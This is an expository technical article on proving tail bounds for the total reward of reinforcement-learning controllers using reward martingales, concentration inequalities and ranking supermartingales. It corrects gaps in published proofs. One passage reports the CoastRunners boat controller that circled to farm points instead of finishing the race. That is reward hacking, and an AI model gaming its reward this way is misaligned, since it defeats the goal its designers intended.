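# Certified tail bounds on the cumulative reward of reinforcement-learning controllers

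## Why the average reward of a controller is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a cart, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the program receives a number, called the reward, for that step. Training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. The trained program is called a controller, or policy. It is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps each observed state to an action.

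A trained controller does not earn the same total reward every time it runs, because sensors err, motors misfire, and the system starts from a slightly different place. The usual practice is to run it many times and report the average total. A certified tail bound is a proven upper limit on the probability that a single run earns a very low total. The subject lies between reinforcement learning and formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

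Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, set out the basic quantities. An episode is one run of the system from a starting state s₀ to a terminal state or a time limit. At step t the controller π picks the action aₜ = π(sₜ), the dynamics f carry the system to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and the step earns a reward rₜ₊₁. The termination time T is the number of steps until the episode reaches a terminal state. Adding up the rewards gives the cumulative reward

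R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

a plain sum, without the discounting of later rewards that textbooks often apply. R is a random quantity, because noise makes one episode differ from the next. Its mean E[R] is the long-run average over episodes. Its lower-tail probability at a threshold c is P(R ≤ c), the chance that an episode collects c or less. Zhi and colleagues assume that T has a finite mean, since a run that never ends may have no final total.

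Two controllers can have the same mean reward but different chances of a very low reward. Suppose the first scores 190 in every episode, while the second scores 200 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the other 5%. Both have a mean of 190 (for the second, 0.95 × 200 = 190), but the chance of scoring below 100 is zero for the first and 5% for the second. If a score of 0 means a crash, the second controller crashes in one of every twenty episodes on average, and a more precise estimate of its mean reward would not reveal this.

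When the total reward has a ceiling, the mean limits how often a controller can score badly. If no episode can exceed 200, a controller with mean 190 can score 100 or less in at most 10% of its episodes. If more episodes scored that low, the mean would be below 190 even if all the others scored 200. But the actual share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and for a machine that can hurt someone, most of the failure rates that matter are in that range. Without a ceiling, the mean doesn't give even this limit, because a few enormous totals can keep it high while nearly every episode goes badly.

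A smaller example has an exact answer, which makes it useful for judging methods. A controller earns 1 per step, including the last, and at each step it fails with probability 0.02, whatever happened before. Failure ends the episode, so R equals T. For the mean m, note that the first step earns 1 and that with probability 0.98 the controller is then back where it began. Hence m = 1 + 0.98m, and m = 50. To collect more than 10, the controller has to get through ten steps in a row without failing, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. So

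P(R ≤ 10) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%.

The mean of 50 describes a typical episode poorly. Half of all episodes end by step 35, and 63.6% end by step 50. A few long episodes (1.8% last more than 200 steps) raise the mean and bring the standard deviation to 49.5, about as large as the mean. The exact value of P(R ≤ 10) is 18.3%, so any number at or above that is a valid upper bound, and the excess over 18.3% shows how loose a method's bound is.

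### CartPole, MountainCar, B1 and B2

Zhi and colleagues test their method on four small control problems, two from a popular software library and two from the verification literature. A low total reward means something different in each problem.

CartPole comes closest to the example above. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and at each step the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version). Every step earns 1, including the last, so the total reward R is the number of steps in the episode. For any c below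 500, the lower-tail probability P(R ≤ c) is therefore the probability that the controller fails within c steps, by letting the pole lean too far or the cart stray too far. The only difference from the earlier example is that the chance of failing at the next step depends on the state.

Gymnasium sets a reward threshold of 475 for CartPole-v1. A controller that balances the pole for the full 500 steps in 95% of episodes and drops it almost immediately in the rest meets this threshold on average, because the successful episodes alone contribute 0.95 × 500 = 475 to the average.

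In MountainCar a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* gives the dynamics in full. With an action a of 0, 1 or 2 (accelerate left, coast, accelerate right), the velocity v and position x change by

v ← v + 0.001(a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x),  x ← x + v.

The engine's force of 0.001 is too weak for the steep part of the slope, where gravity contributes up to 0.0025, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. It starts at rest with x between −0.6 and −0.4, and the episode ends at x ≥ 0.5 or after 200 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the total reward R is minus the number of steps, and its lower tail corresponds to slow episodes. For example, P(R ≤ −150) is the probability that the car needs 150 steps or more. Cars that don't arrive before the episode ends all receive −200.

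B1 and B2 are two-dimensional systems from *ReachNN* (2019), a paper on proving which states a system can reach under a neural-network controller. They don't represent any particular physical system. The state is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the controller sets a number u and holds it for 0.2 time units while the state follows a differential equation. *Verisig 2.0*, a later paper by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues on the same kind of proof, uses the same equations, starting sets and goals.

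| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of x₁ | x₂ | x₂ − x₁³ |
| Rate of change of x₂ | u·x₂² − x₁ | u |
| Starting set | x₁ in [0.8, 0.9], x₂ in [0.5, 0.6] | x₁ and x₂ in [0.7, 0.9] |
| Goal set | x₁ in [0, 0.2], x₂ in [0.05, 0.3] | x₁ in [−0.3, 0.1], x₂ in [−0.35, 0.5] |
| Control periods to the goal in *ReachNN* | 35 | 9 |

The original question about these systems is whether every trajectory from the starting set ends up in the goal set, which involves no chance. A tool either proves that this holds or returns "unknown", which does not mean the answer is no. For one B2 controller, Ivanov and colleagues got "unknown" from all four tools they compared. The question needs no reward, and neither verification paper defines one. Zhi and colleagues train controllers on B1 and B2 by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward, but their paper does not give the function. A threshold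 on the total reward therefore has no obvious meaning on these two systems, whereas it does on CartPole.

### The reward function sets the meaning of the bound

Whether low reward indicates failure in CartPole depends entirely on how the designers chose to score it. Gymnasium offers an alternative scoring rule, based on an older convention, that gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode fails. Under that rule, the total is −1 whether the pole falls at step 10 or step 400. The tail of R therefore no longer separates early falls from late ones, even though the physics and the controller are unchanged.

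In MountainCar, a car that rolls back into the left-hand wall stops, and the collision affects the reward only through the time lost. A controller that hits the wall in every episode could therefore have an excellent tail bound.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a controller they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The controller found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Because circling earns points steadily, a correct proof that this controller rarely scores low might have been easy to get, but it would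 have covered only the points and not whether the boat finished the race.

A threshold on the reward represents safety only as well as the reward function does. This limit applies to every method for bounding R, however sharp, because a bound on R cannot show how well the reward function represents safety.

### Estimates, confidence bounds and certified bounds

People use three different kinds of number to describe the tail of a controller's reward distribution, and the numbers can look identical on the page. Suppose someone simulates 1,000 episodes of the controller that fails with probability 0.02 per step, and 171 of them end by step 10. The plain estimate of P(R ≤ 10) is 17.1%, which is too low, but a reader can't tell that from the figure alone.

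A confidence bound adds a margin to allow for an unlucky sample. For the same 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper bound of 21.0%. This method gives a wrong bound for at most 5% of such batches, but any particular batch may be one of them. The bound also applies only to the system that produced the episodes, even if that was a simulator.

A certified bound does not depend on which runs were sampled. It is proved from a stated model of the dynamics, the controller and the noise, just as the 18.3% tail probability follows from a failure probability of 0.02 per step over ten steps. The bound may not hold if the model is wrong. If the real machine fails with probability 0.03 per step, the true tail probability is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%, so a certified bound of 20% is false for that machine even though the proof is correct.

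Bacci and Parker compute such a certificate in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They start with the controller's neural network, a deterministic model of the environment that they assume is known, and a model of hardware faults. In their experiments, each action executes twice by mistake with probability 0.2. Testing cannot cover this setting exhaustively, because there are infinitely many starting states. So they group states into boxes and work out which actions the network can choose inside each box. They then compute the highest failure probability that any behaviour consistent with the boxes allows, which is an upper bound on the true probability. They applied this to a version of CartPole where failing within k steps is the same event as collecting a reward of at most k, so their failure bounds are also tail bounds on the reward. They reached a horizon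 of seven steps, using up to about 75,000 abstract states and half an hour of computing. Seven steps is a very small part of a 500-step episode, which is a good reason to look for proofs that do not have to follow the system forward step by step.

### Random noise and adversaries

A certificate also depends on where the disturbance comes from. Bacci (2022), in *Formal verification of deep reinforcement learning agents*, separates sensor noise, actuator faults, and controllers that choose their actions at random. Zhi and colleagues treat only sensor noise, also called observation noise. In their model, the controller receives sₜ + δₜ in place of the true state sₜ, where the error δₜ comes from a fixed probability distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one. The controller acts on this noisy observation, but the system moves from the true state, which the error does not change.

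The equation looks the same with an adversary as with random errors, but an adversary picks δₜ, within a size limit, to do as much damage as possible, and may use everything that has happened so far to do it. Suppose the controller in the running example fails at a step only when the sensor error lands in the worst 2% of its range. Random errors land there once in fifty steps on average, which gives a mean reward of 50 and P(R ≤ 10) = 18.3%. An adversary that can choose any error in the same range picks one from the worst 2% at the first step, so every episode collects a reward of exactly 1 and P(R ≤ 10) rises to 100%.

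A bound proved for random noise gives no guarantee against an attacker, even one who stays within the range of that noise. Zhi and colleagues cite adversarial attacks as one motive for their work, but their theorems assume a fixed noise distribution.

### Fair and unfair games

The proofs that avoid following the system step by step rely on martingales, an idea from the theory of gambling. In the simplest example, a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, winning 1 on heads and losing 1 on tails. The player's expected fortune after the next toss equals the present fortune, whatever the earlier tosses were. A random process with this property is called a martingale.

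If heads comes up with probability 0.4, the expected change per toss is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the fortune is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. With heads at 0.6, the expected change is +0.2 and the fortune is a submartingale, whose expected next value is never below the present one. The prefix describes the present value, which in a supermartingale is at or above the expected next value, so the names can seem reversed when the player of a "super" game loses on average. A fair game satisfies both definitions. The formal versions, which Zhi and colleagues give in their appendix, condition on the whole history so far and require the mean of the process's absolute value to be finite at every step.

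These processes are useful because a condition on single steps bounds the expected value after any fixed number of steps. For example, a player who starts the 0.4 game with 10 has an expected fortune of at most 10 after any fixed number of tosses. To show this, we only have to check that each toss is unfavourable or fair. We don't have to list the possible sequences of heads and tails, and there are more than a million of them after twenty tosses.

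Payments can also cancel the drift. If the house gives the player 0.2 after every toss of the 0.4 game, the fortune with these payments included is a martingale again. A reward martingale is built the same way, with a function of the state in place of the fortune and the reward earned at each step in place of the payment.

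## Bounding the expected reward with a reward martingale

A function h that assigns each state an estimate of the reward still to come can bound a controller's mean reward without simulation. If h at every state is at least the next step's reward plus the average of h at the next state, then h at the starting state is at least the mean reward of the whole episode, up to a small correction and under two side conditions. If h is instead at most that sum at every state, its starting value bounds the mean from below. Any h that passes the one-step check will work, whether it is a polynomial, a neural network or a number picked by hand.

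### Origins in program analysis

The method comes from research on programs that make random choices. In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) looked for martingales, which are expressions in a program's variables whose expected value stays the same from one step to the next. In one of their programs, a tortoise races a hare, starting 30 units ahead and advancing by 1 at every step. At each step, the hare has probability 1/2 of jumping forward by a random distance between 0 and 10, so it advances by 2.5 on average. The race ends when the hare is in front. If the tortoise is at position t and the hare at x, then 5t − 2x is a martingale, because at each step 5t increases by 5 and 2x increases by 5 on average. The tortoise's lead, t − x, shrinks by 1.5 per step on average, and they use this to prove that the race ends with probability 1.

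These programs had no costs or rewards. *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) added a command that charges a positive or negative cost each time it runs, and bounded the expected total cost until the program stops. One application is Bitcoin mining, where electricity is a positive cost and a mining reward is a negative one.

In a smaller example of theirs, the expected total cost can be computed exactly. A whole number x goes up by 1 with probability 1/4 and down by 1 with probability 3/4, until it reaches 0. After each move, the program adds the new x to the total cost with probability 2/3 and subtracts it with probability 1/3. Let h(x) = (x² + x)/3. One pass through the loop costs (x − ½)/3 on average, and the average value of h afterwards is (x² + ½)/3. These add up to h(x), so the expected total cost is exactly (x² + x)/3, or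 about 3,367 for a start at x = 100.

A controller and its environment form a program of the same kind, a loop that draws a sensor error, computes an action, moves the system and collects a reward until the state is terminal. Zhi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, were the first to apply reward martingales to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They train a neural network to represent h, whereas Wang and colleagues search for h among polynomials. Peixin Wang is an author of both papers. Certified bounds on total reward already existed for smoothed policies, which deliberately add noise to their observations, as Mu, Marcolino and colleagues point out in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*.

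### The one-step conditions

Zhi and colleagues call a control system with observation noise a perturbed system. When the sensor error is δ, the system moves from the true state s to s′ = f(s, π(s + δ)). The controller π and the dynamics f are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from δ.

The pre-expectation of h at a non-terminal state s is the mean reward of the next step, r(s), plus the expected value of h at the next state:

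pre_h(s) = r(s) + E[h(s′)].

A reward martingale is a function h that lies between two constants K and K′ at every terminal state and satisfies either pre_h(s) ≤ h(s) at every non-terminal state s or pre_h(s) ≥ h(s) at every such state. Zhi and colleagues call the first kind an upper reward supermartingale and the second a lower reward submartingale.

| | Upper reward martingale | Lower reward martingale |
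|---|---|---|
| At every non-terminal state | pre_h(s) ≤ h(s) | pre_h(s) ≥ h(s) |
| At every terminal state | K ≤ h(s) ≤ K′ | K ≤ h(s) ≤ K′ |
| Bound on the mean reward from s₀ | E[R] ≤ h(s₀) − K | E[R] ≥ h(s₀) − K′ |

The controller that earns 1 per step and fails with probability 0.02 at each step has two states, running and failed. Let h equal a in the running state and 0 in the failed state, so that K = K′ = 0. The pre-expectation in the running state is 1 + 0.98a. With a = 60 this is 59.8, below 60, so the mean reward is at most 60. With a = 40 it is 40.2, above 40, so the mean is at least 40. With a = 50 it is 50, so both conditions hold and the mean is 50.

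No reward is left to collect at a terminal state, so the natural value of h there is 0, which Wang and colleagues require. A trained neural network will hardly ever equal 0 throughout a region of states, which is a good reason to allow a range of values. Zhi and colleagues set K = −0.01 and K′ = 0.01 in their experiments, which loosens each bound by 0.01.

The race between the tortoise and the hare shows how a wider range of final values loosens the bounds. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the total reward is the length of the race. Let h be the tortoise's lead divided by 1.5. The lead shrinks by 1.5 per step on average, so h falls by 1 on average while the reward adds 1, and both one-step conditions hold with equality. The lead starts at 30, so h starts at 20. At the end the hare is ahead by at most 9 (a jump of 10 less the tortoise's last step), so h finishes between −6 and 0. The mean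 length of the race is therefore between 20 and 26 steps. The bounds differ by 6 only because the proof does not include a calculation of how far the hare overshoots.

### From one step to the whole episode

The proof follows a single quantity through the episode, namely the reward collected so far plus the guess at the reward still to come:

Yₙ = r₁ + … + rₙ + h(sₙ).

At the start nothing has come in yet, so Y₀ = h(s₀). Suppose h is an upper reward martingale and the episode is still running after n steps. The next step adds a reward and replaces h(sₙ) with h(sₙ₊₁). On average, therefore,

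E[Yₙ₊₁ | the first n steps] = Yₙ − h(sₙ) + pre_h(sₙ) ≤ Yₙ.

This makes Y a supermartingale. If we freeze it when the episode ends, its mean after any fixed number of steps is at most h(s₀).

We need to bound the mean of Y at the termination time T, which is random and may have no upper limit. The optional stopping theorem gives this bound if T has a finite mean and Y never changes by more than some constant C in one step. Under these conditions, Y stays within C·T of its starting value up to time T, and C·T has a finite mean. By dominated convergence, we can then let the fixed number of steps grow without limit and exchange the limit with the mean, which gives E[Y_T] ≤ h(s₀).

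At the end of the episode Y_T = R + h(s_T), and h(s_T) is at least K. So

E[R] ≤ E[Y_T] − K ≤ h(s₀) − K.

For a lower reward martingale, the inequalities reverse. Y is then a submartingale, E[Y_T] ≥ h(s₀), and h(s_T) ≤ K′, so E[R] ≥ h(s₀) − K′.

The constant C is the largest one-step change in h plus the largest absolute value of a reward. In their appendix, Zhi and colleagues use the largest reward instead of the largest absolute value. In MountainCar, for example, every step has a reward of −1, so the largest reward is −1 but the largest absolute value is 1. The proof requires the absolute value and is correct with that change.

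### What fails without the side conditions

A fair coin game shows why the mean termination time must be finite. A player starts with 10, wins or loses 1 on each toss, and plays until the money is gone. Let every toss earn a reward of 0, and let h be the player's fortune. The game is fair, so both one-step conditions hold with equality. The fortune ends at 0 and never changes by more than 1 per toss. The table would then give a mean reward of at least 10, but every episode earns 0. The player goes broke with probability 1, but the mean number of tosses is infinite, so the proof fails.

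The limit on one-step changes matters even when T has a finite mean. Add a step counter to the failing controller, and let h be 50 + 50/0.98ⁿ if it is still running after n steps, and 0 after it fails. The one-step condition holds with equality again:

1 + 0.98 × (50 + 50/0.98ⁿ⁺¹) = 50 + 50/0.98ⁿ.

At the start h is 100, so the table would give a mean reward of at least 100, twice the true value. The error comes from the second term. A controller survives n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ and then has an excess of 50/0.98ⁿ, so the mean excess stays at 50 for every n, although every episode ends with an excess of 0. The excess also makes the drop in h at failure grow without limit, which violates the side condition.

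This cannot happen under the assumptions of Zhi and colleagues, because a continuous h on a closed and bounded state space has a largest and a smallest value. Wang and colleagues extend the optional stopping theorem to let the one-step changes grow like a power of n, provided that the probability of the program still running after n steps falls exponentially. A power of n grows too slowly to offset that decay, whereas 1/0.98ⁿ offsets it exactly.

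Upper bounds are easier to prove when all the rewards and all the values of h are at least 0. The reward collected in the first n steps plus the value of h at the state reached has a mean of at most h(s₀). Since h is never negative, the mean of the collected reward alone is also at most h(s₀). This holds for every n and so for the whole episode, and Wang and colleagues prove the bound without any limit on one-step changes. This argument does not work for lower bounds. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) shows that the one-step inequality alone is unsound for them, and gives extra conditions that make it sound.

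For a controller, the lower bound on the reward is usually the one that matters. In CartPole, rewards are positive, so a safety argument needs the bound that is harder to obtain. In MountainCar, the total reward is minus the number of steps, so an upper bound on the number of steps, which is easier to obtain, gives a lower bound on the reward.

To check that the mean termination time is finite, Zhi and colleagues use the method from *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022). The method trains a neural network to represent a ranking supermartingale, a function that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step before termination. The mean termination time is then at most the function's starting value divided by ε. For the failing controller, the function can be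 1 while the controller runs and 0 after it fails. Its value falls by 0.02 per step on average before failure, so the mean termination time is at most 1/0.02 = 50 steps.

The ranking function divided by ε is an upper reward martingale for a reward of 1 per step. Both this function and the reward are nonnegative, so the bound holds without any prior knowledge of T, and the argument is not circular. A time limit also guarantees termination, but then the state must include the step counter. Otherwise an episode could stop with the pole still upright, in a state where h is far from 0.

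### Which action earns the reward

As written, the definitions of Zhi and colleagues compute the pre-expectation with a next state that depends on the noise, but with the reward for π(s), the action the controller would take if it observed the true state. The actual process earns the reward for π(s + δ), the action chosen from the noisy observation.

This makes no difference in CartPole and MountainCar, where every step earns the same reward, but it matters when rewards depend on the action. Suppose the noise makes the controller take the right action 70% of the time, a harmless but useless one 28% of the time, and a fatal one 2% of the time, and only the right action earns 1. Each step earns 0.7 on average and an episode lasts 50 steps on average, so the mean reward is 0.7 × 50 = 35. Under the definition as written, the reward term is 1, the function with h = 50 before failure passes both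 checks, and the theorem wrongly gives a lower bound of 50 on the mean reward.

The limit on one-step changes has a similar gap. Zhi and colleagues compare h(s) with h at the state that follows the noise-free action. For the failing controller, that action never causes a failure, so the largest change under this definition is 0, while the real process drops from 50 to 0 when it fails. The bound on the mean still holds because it needs only a finite limit, and a continuous h on a closed and bounded set has one. The tail bound is more at risk because its formula depends on the size of the limit.

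Both gaps are easy to close. The reward term should be the average reward over the noise, which is what r(s) means above, and the limit on changes should cover the next states for every possible error. The proof then works as written. The test that Zhi and colleagues run on a trained h is already safe for the reward, because it replaces the reward with the largest value (for upper bounds) or the smallest value (for lower bounds) that any action could earn. This makes the bounds looser. In the example above, those values are 1 and 0, and the best bounds with h = 0 after failure would be 50 and 0, while the true mean is 35.

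### The value function as an exact certificate

Reinforcement learning already has a name for the perfect guess. The value function V(s) is the mean reward that a controller collects from state s onwards. Separating the first step from the rest gives

V(s) = r(s) + E[V(s′)],

with V = 0 at terminal states. This is the Bellman equation, in its form without discounting. It means that V is an upper and a lower reward martingale at once, with K = K′ = 0, so it gives the mean exactly. Solving the equation for a neural-network controller with continuous states is rarely possible. For a certificate it's enough to replace the equality with an inequality, which leaves many functions to choose from.

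Many training methods also produce an approximate value function. It usually errs upwards in some states and downwards in others, so it is neither kind of reward martingale, but it can still give a bound when used as h. If h is 0 at terminal states and the two sides of the Bellman equation never differ by more than e, then h(s₀) differs from the true mean by at most e times the mean termination time. For the failing controller, a guess of 45 gives 1 + 0.98 × 45 = 45.1, an error of 0.1 per step. Over 50 steps this adds up to 5, exactly the distance from 45 to the true value. Small one-step errors can therefore loosen the bound a great deal when episodes are long.

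Most of these value functions also discount later rewards, multiplying the value of the next state by a factor γ below 1. If rewards are never negative, an exact discounted value function is a lower reward martingale, because removing the discount can only raise the right-hand side. With γ = 0.99, the failing controller has a discounted value of about 33.6, which proves that its mean reward is at least that high. This bound is about a third below the true mean of 50.

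Abate, Contro and colleagues use the same link to prove yes-or-no requirements in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). They describe each requirement with two sets of states, A and B, where a system that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. For example, if A contains every state and B is a charging dock, a robot must keep returning to the dock forever. Certifying such a requirement takes a non-negative function W whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at states in A outside B, and does not rise at states outside both sets.

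Abate and colleagues construct W from a reward of 1 for each step in B, or in a region from which the system will never visit A or B again, and 0 for every other step. The expected discounted total reward, V, is at most C = 1/(1 − γ), so W = C − V is never negative. Where the reward is 0, the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = γE[V(s′)], so on average V grows by a factor of 1/γ per step as the reward gets closer, and W falls.

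In one example, a number starts at 100, halves at every step with a small random disturbance, and needs seven steps to settle between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, W starts at about 6.8 and reaches 0 when the number settles. The theorem assumes that the controller meets the requirement with probability 1 and that a single upper bound holds for the mean time to reach the rewarded states from every state in A. A second reward design, which rewards visits to B and penalizes visits to A outside B, does not require knowing in advance which regions the system never leaves.

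They tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with slippery moves. For each of eight requirements, they used one controller that met it and one that did not. The value functions of all eight good controllers passed the check and those of all eight bad ones failed it, including that of a controller that met its requirement with probability 83%. They could solve the Bellman equation exactly on a grid, but they leave continuous states, where a neural network would only approximate V, to future work.

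## From the expected reward to the probability of a bad episode

A lower reward martingale h puts the mean reward at d = h(s₀) − K′ or above, but a single episode can still end far below d. To bound the chance of that, we can reuse the process from the previous proof, the reward collected so far plus the value of h at the current state:

Yₙ = r₁ + … + rₙ + h(sₙ).

Y starts at h(s₀) and ends at R + h(s_T), which is at most R + K′. If an episode collects c or less, Y ends at c + K′ or lower, so it has fallen by at least d − c from its starting value. Hence

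P(R ≤ c) ≤ P(Y_T ≤ Y₀ − (d − c)).

Y is a submartingale, so its mean never falls, but Y itself can still fall by chance. The probability of a large fall depends on how far Y can move in one step and on how many steps the episode has. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds this probability for a fixed number of steps, and a ranking supermartingale limits the number of steps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) write in *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* that applying Azuma's inequality to a supermartingale was the only technique earlier work had used to get such bounds for programs that make random choices.

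### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Let X be a submartingale. Suppose that at every step, given everything that has happened so far, the next change in X lies in some interval of width w. Then for any number of steps n and any λ > 0,

P(Xₙ ≤ X₀ − λ) ≤ exp(−2λ²/(n·w²)).

For a supermartingale, the same formula bounds the chance of a rise of λ or more.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t. For any θ > 0, a fall of at least λ means that exp(θ(X₀ − Xₙ)) is at least exp(θλ). By Hoeffding's lemma, each step multiplies the mean of this exponential by at most exp(θ²w²/8). After n steps, Markov's inequality therefore bounds the probability of such a fall by exp(nθ²w²/8 − θλ). Setting θ = 4λ/(n·w²) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

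A fair coin is tossed 100 times, and each toss wins or loses 1. Every change lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2, and the chance of being down by 20 or more at the end is at most exp(−2 × 400/(100 × 4)) = exp(−2), or 13.5%. The exact probability is 2.8%.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fall after n steps is less than w·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2), which is essentially the form given in *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025). For δ = 5%, this bound is about 1.22·w·√n, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles the bound. The paper also quotes a version that holds at all times simultaneously, with a larger constant and a slowly growing extra term. That version still grows with the square root of time, so we still need to know how long an episode can last.

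The interval may also move from step to step, as long as the history so far determines where it lies. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) uses a version with such "predictable ranges". For a controller, this means w only has to cover the spread of r + h(s′) that sensor error can cause at one state, because the error is the only source of uncertainty once we know the current state s. If there is no noise, w is 0 and the inequality correctly gives probability 0, since every episode then collects at least d.

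### How long an episode can last

A ranking supermartingale η decreases by at least ε per step on average, so the termination time T has a mean of at most η(s₀)/ε. Lechner and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to this mean to get a first tail bound, P(T ≥ t) ≤ η(s₀)/(ε·t).

A bound that shrinks exponentially takes one more construction. Let Zₙ = η(sₙ) + ε·min(n, T), which adds back the guaranteed decrease for every step taken. Z is a supermartingale. Suppose that one step changes η by an amount in an interval of width u, whatever the noise does. Adding ε shifts this interval without widening it, so the steps of Z also have width u. If the episode is still running after n steps, then η(sₙ) is at least 0 and Zₙ is at least εn. Z has therefore risen by at least εn − η(s₀), and for n > η(s₀)/ε the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

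P(T > n) ≤ exp(−2(εn − η(s₀))²/(n·u²)).

Expanding the square and dropping a term that only helps, we get

P(T > n) ≤ a·exp(−b·n), with a = exp(4ε·η(s₀)/u²) and b = 2ε²/u².

Zhi and colleagues derive the bound this way in their appendix and call the result the concentration property. They print a 2 in the constant a where the expansion gives a 4, so their stated bound is slightly smaller than the proof supports.

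For the failing controller, the ranking function used earlier (1 before failure, 0 after) has ε = 0.02 and u = 1, so a = 1.083 and b = 0.0008. The true probability of surviving n steps, 0.98ⁿ, shrinks at a rate of 0.0202 per step, about 25 times b.

| Steps n | Exact P(T > n) | Bound from Markov's inequality | Bound a·exp(−b·n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3% | 49.5% | 100% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 24.9% | 92.3% |
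| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 48.7% |
| 5,000 | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The simpler Markov bound is tighter up to about 6,100 steps, more than 120 times the mean episode length. Both bounds come from the same function η, so a verifier can compute both and keep the smaller.

Lechner and colleagues also state an exponential bound, but their formula uses a limit c on how far the state moves in one step, where the argument requires a limit on how much η changes. The difference matters because multiplying η and ε by 1,000 gives an equally good ranking supermartingale for the same system without changing c. If the running and failed states are a distance of 1 apart, their formula with the rescaled η puts P(T ≥ 200) below 10⁻¹⁹, while the true value is 1.8%. We can correct the formula by multiplying c by the Lipschitz constant of η, the largest factor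 by which η can magnify a change in its input.

### Combining the two bounds

The tail theorem of Zhi and colleagues combines these two ingredients. Its proof has a gap, but the ingredients are easy to combine correctly.

Pick a cutoff n. An episode with a reward of c or less either lasts more than n steps or ends within n steps. The chance of the first case is at most P(T > n). For the second, freeze Y at its final value when the episode ends. The frozen process is still a submartingale with steps of width at most w, and after n steps it equals Y_T. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality with λ = d − c then bounds the chance that it has fallen far enough. For every c below d and every n,

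P(R ≤ c) ≤ P(T > n) + exp(−2(d − c)²/(n·w²)).

Freezing does not weaken the bound here. *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales* (2011) proves a refined form of the inequality that covers the most extreme value reached at any time up to n, so ending the episode at an unlucky moment can't raise the probability above the bound.

A larger n makes the first term smaller and the second term larger. To see the trade-off, let the coin game end with probability 0.02 after every toss, independently of the coin, so that it lasts 50 tosses on average. Each toss again earns 1 or −1. With h = 0 everywhere, both one-step conditions hold with equality, d is 0 and w is 2. The exact chance of a total of −20 or less is 1.0%. The bound depends heavily on what we know about the length of the game:

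| Bound used for P(T > n) | Best n | Resulting bound on P(R ≤ −20) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, 0.98ⁿ | 100 | 26.8% |
| Markov's inequality | about 140 | 59.4% |
| a·exp(−b·n) | about 6,400 | 97.6% |

In the last row, the weak termination bound forces the number of steps n into the thousands, and over that many steps the Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the probability of a fall of 20 is close to 1. A sharper analysis of the termination time would help more than a better h, since h is already exact.

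When P(T > n) shrinks like exp(−b·n), the two terms are about equal at n = √2·(d − c)/(w·√b), which is 99.5 in the first row. The resulting bound is roughly exp(−√(2b)·(d − c)/w), up to a constant factor, so it falls exponentially as the threshold moves away from d. The true tail of the coin game also falls exponentially, by a factor of about 0.82 for each further unit of loss.

In some problems we can drop one of the two terms. If every step earns at least 1, an episode that collects c or less has at most c steps, so we can take n = c and drop P(T > n). We can also drop P(T > n) when episodes have a time limit of n steps, provided that the state includes the step counter. In MountainCar, where an episode's reward is low only because the episode is slow, a ranking supermartingale bounds the lower tail without a reward martingale.

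### The gap in the published proof

Zhi and colleagues begin in the same way, with a split at a cutoff that they call n\*. For episodes that end within n\* steps, they have to bound the chance that Y_T has fallen by λ. At this point the printed proof replaces Y_T with Y₁, the value after a single step, and applies the inequality for one step. The result, in the notation used here, is

P(R ≤ c) ≤ a·exp(−b·n\*) + exp(−2(d − c)²/w²).

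The second term no longer contains the factor n. The cutoff n\* now appears only in the first term, which tends to zero as n\* grows. If this were right, the length of an episode would have no effect on how far its reward can fall below d.

The game of exactly 100 fair tosses is a counterexample. With h = 0 and d = 0, the chance of a total of −20 or less is 2.8%. The proof replaces this event with a loss of 20 on a single toss, which has probability 0. The one-step formula with w = 2 gives exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Every game ends at step 100, so the termination term is 0 for any cutoff of 100 or more and adds nothing to the bound. With the factor n restored, the formula gives 13.5%.

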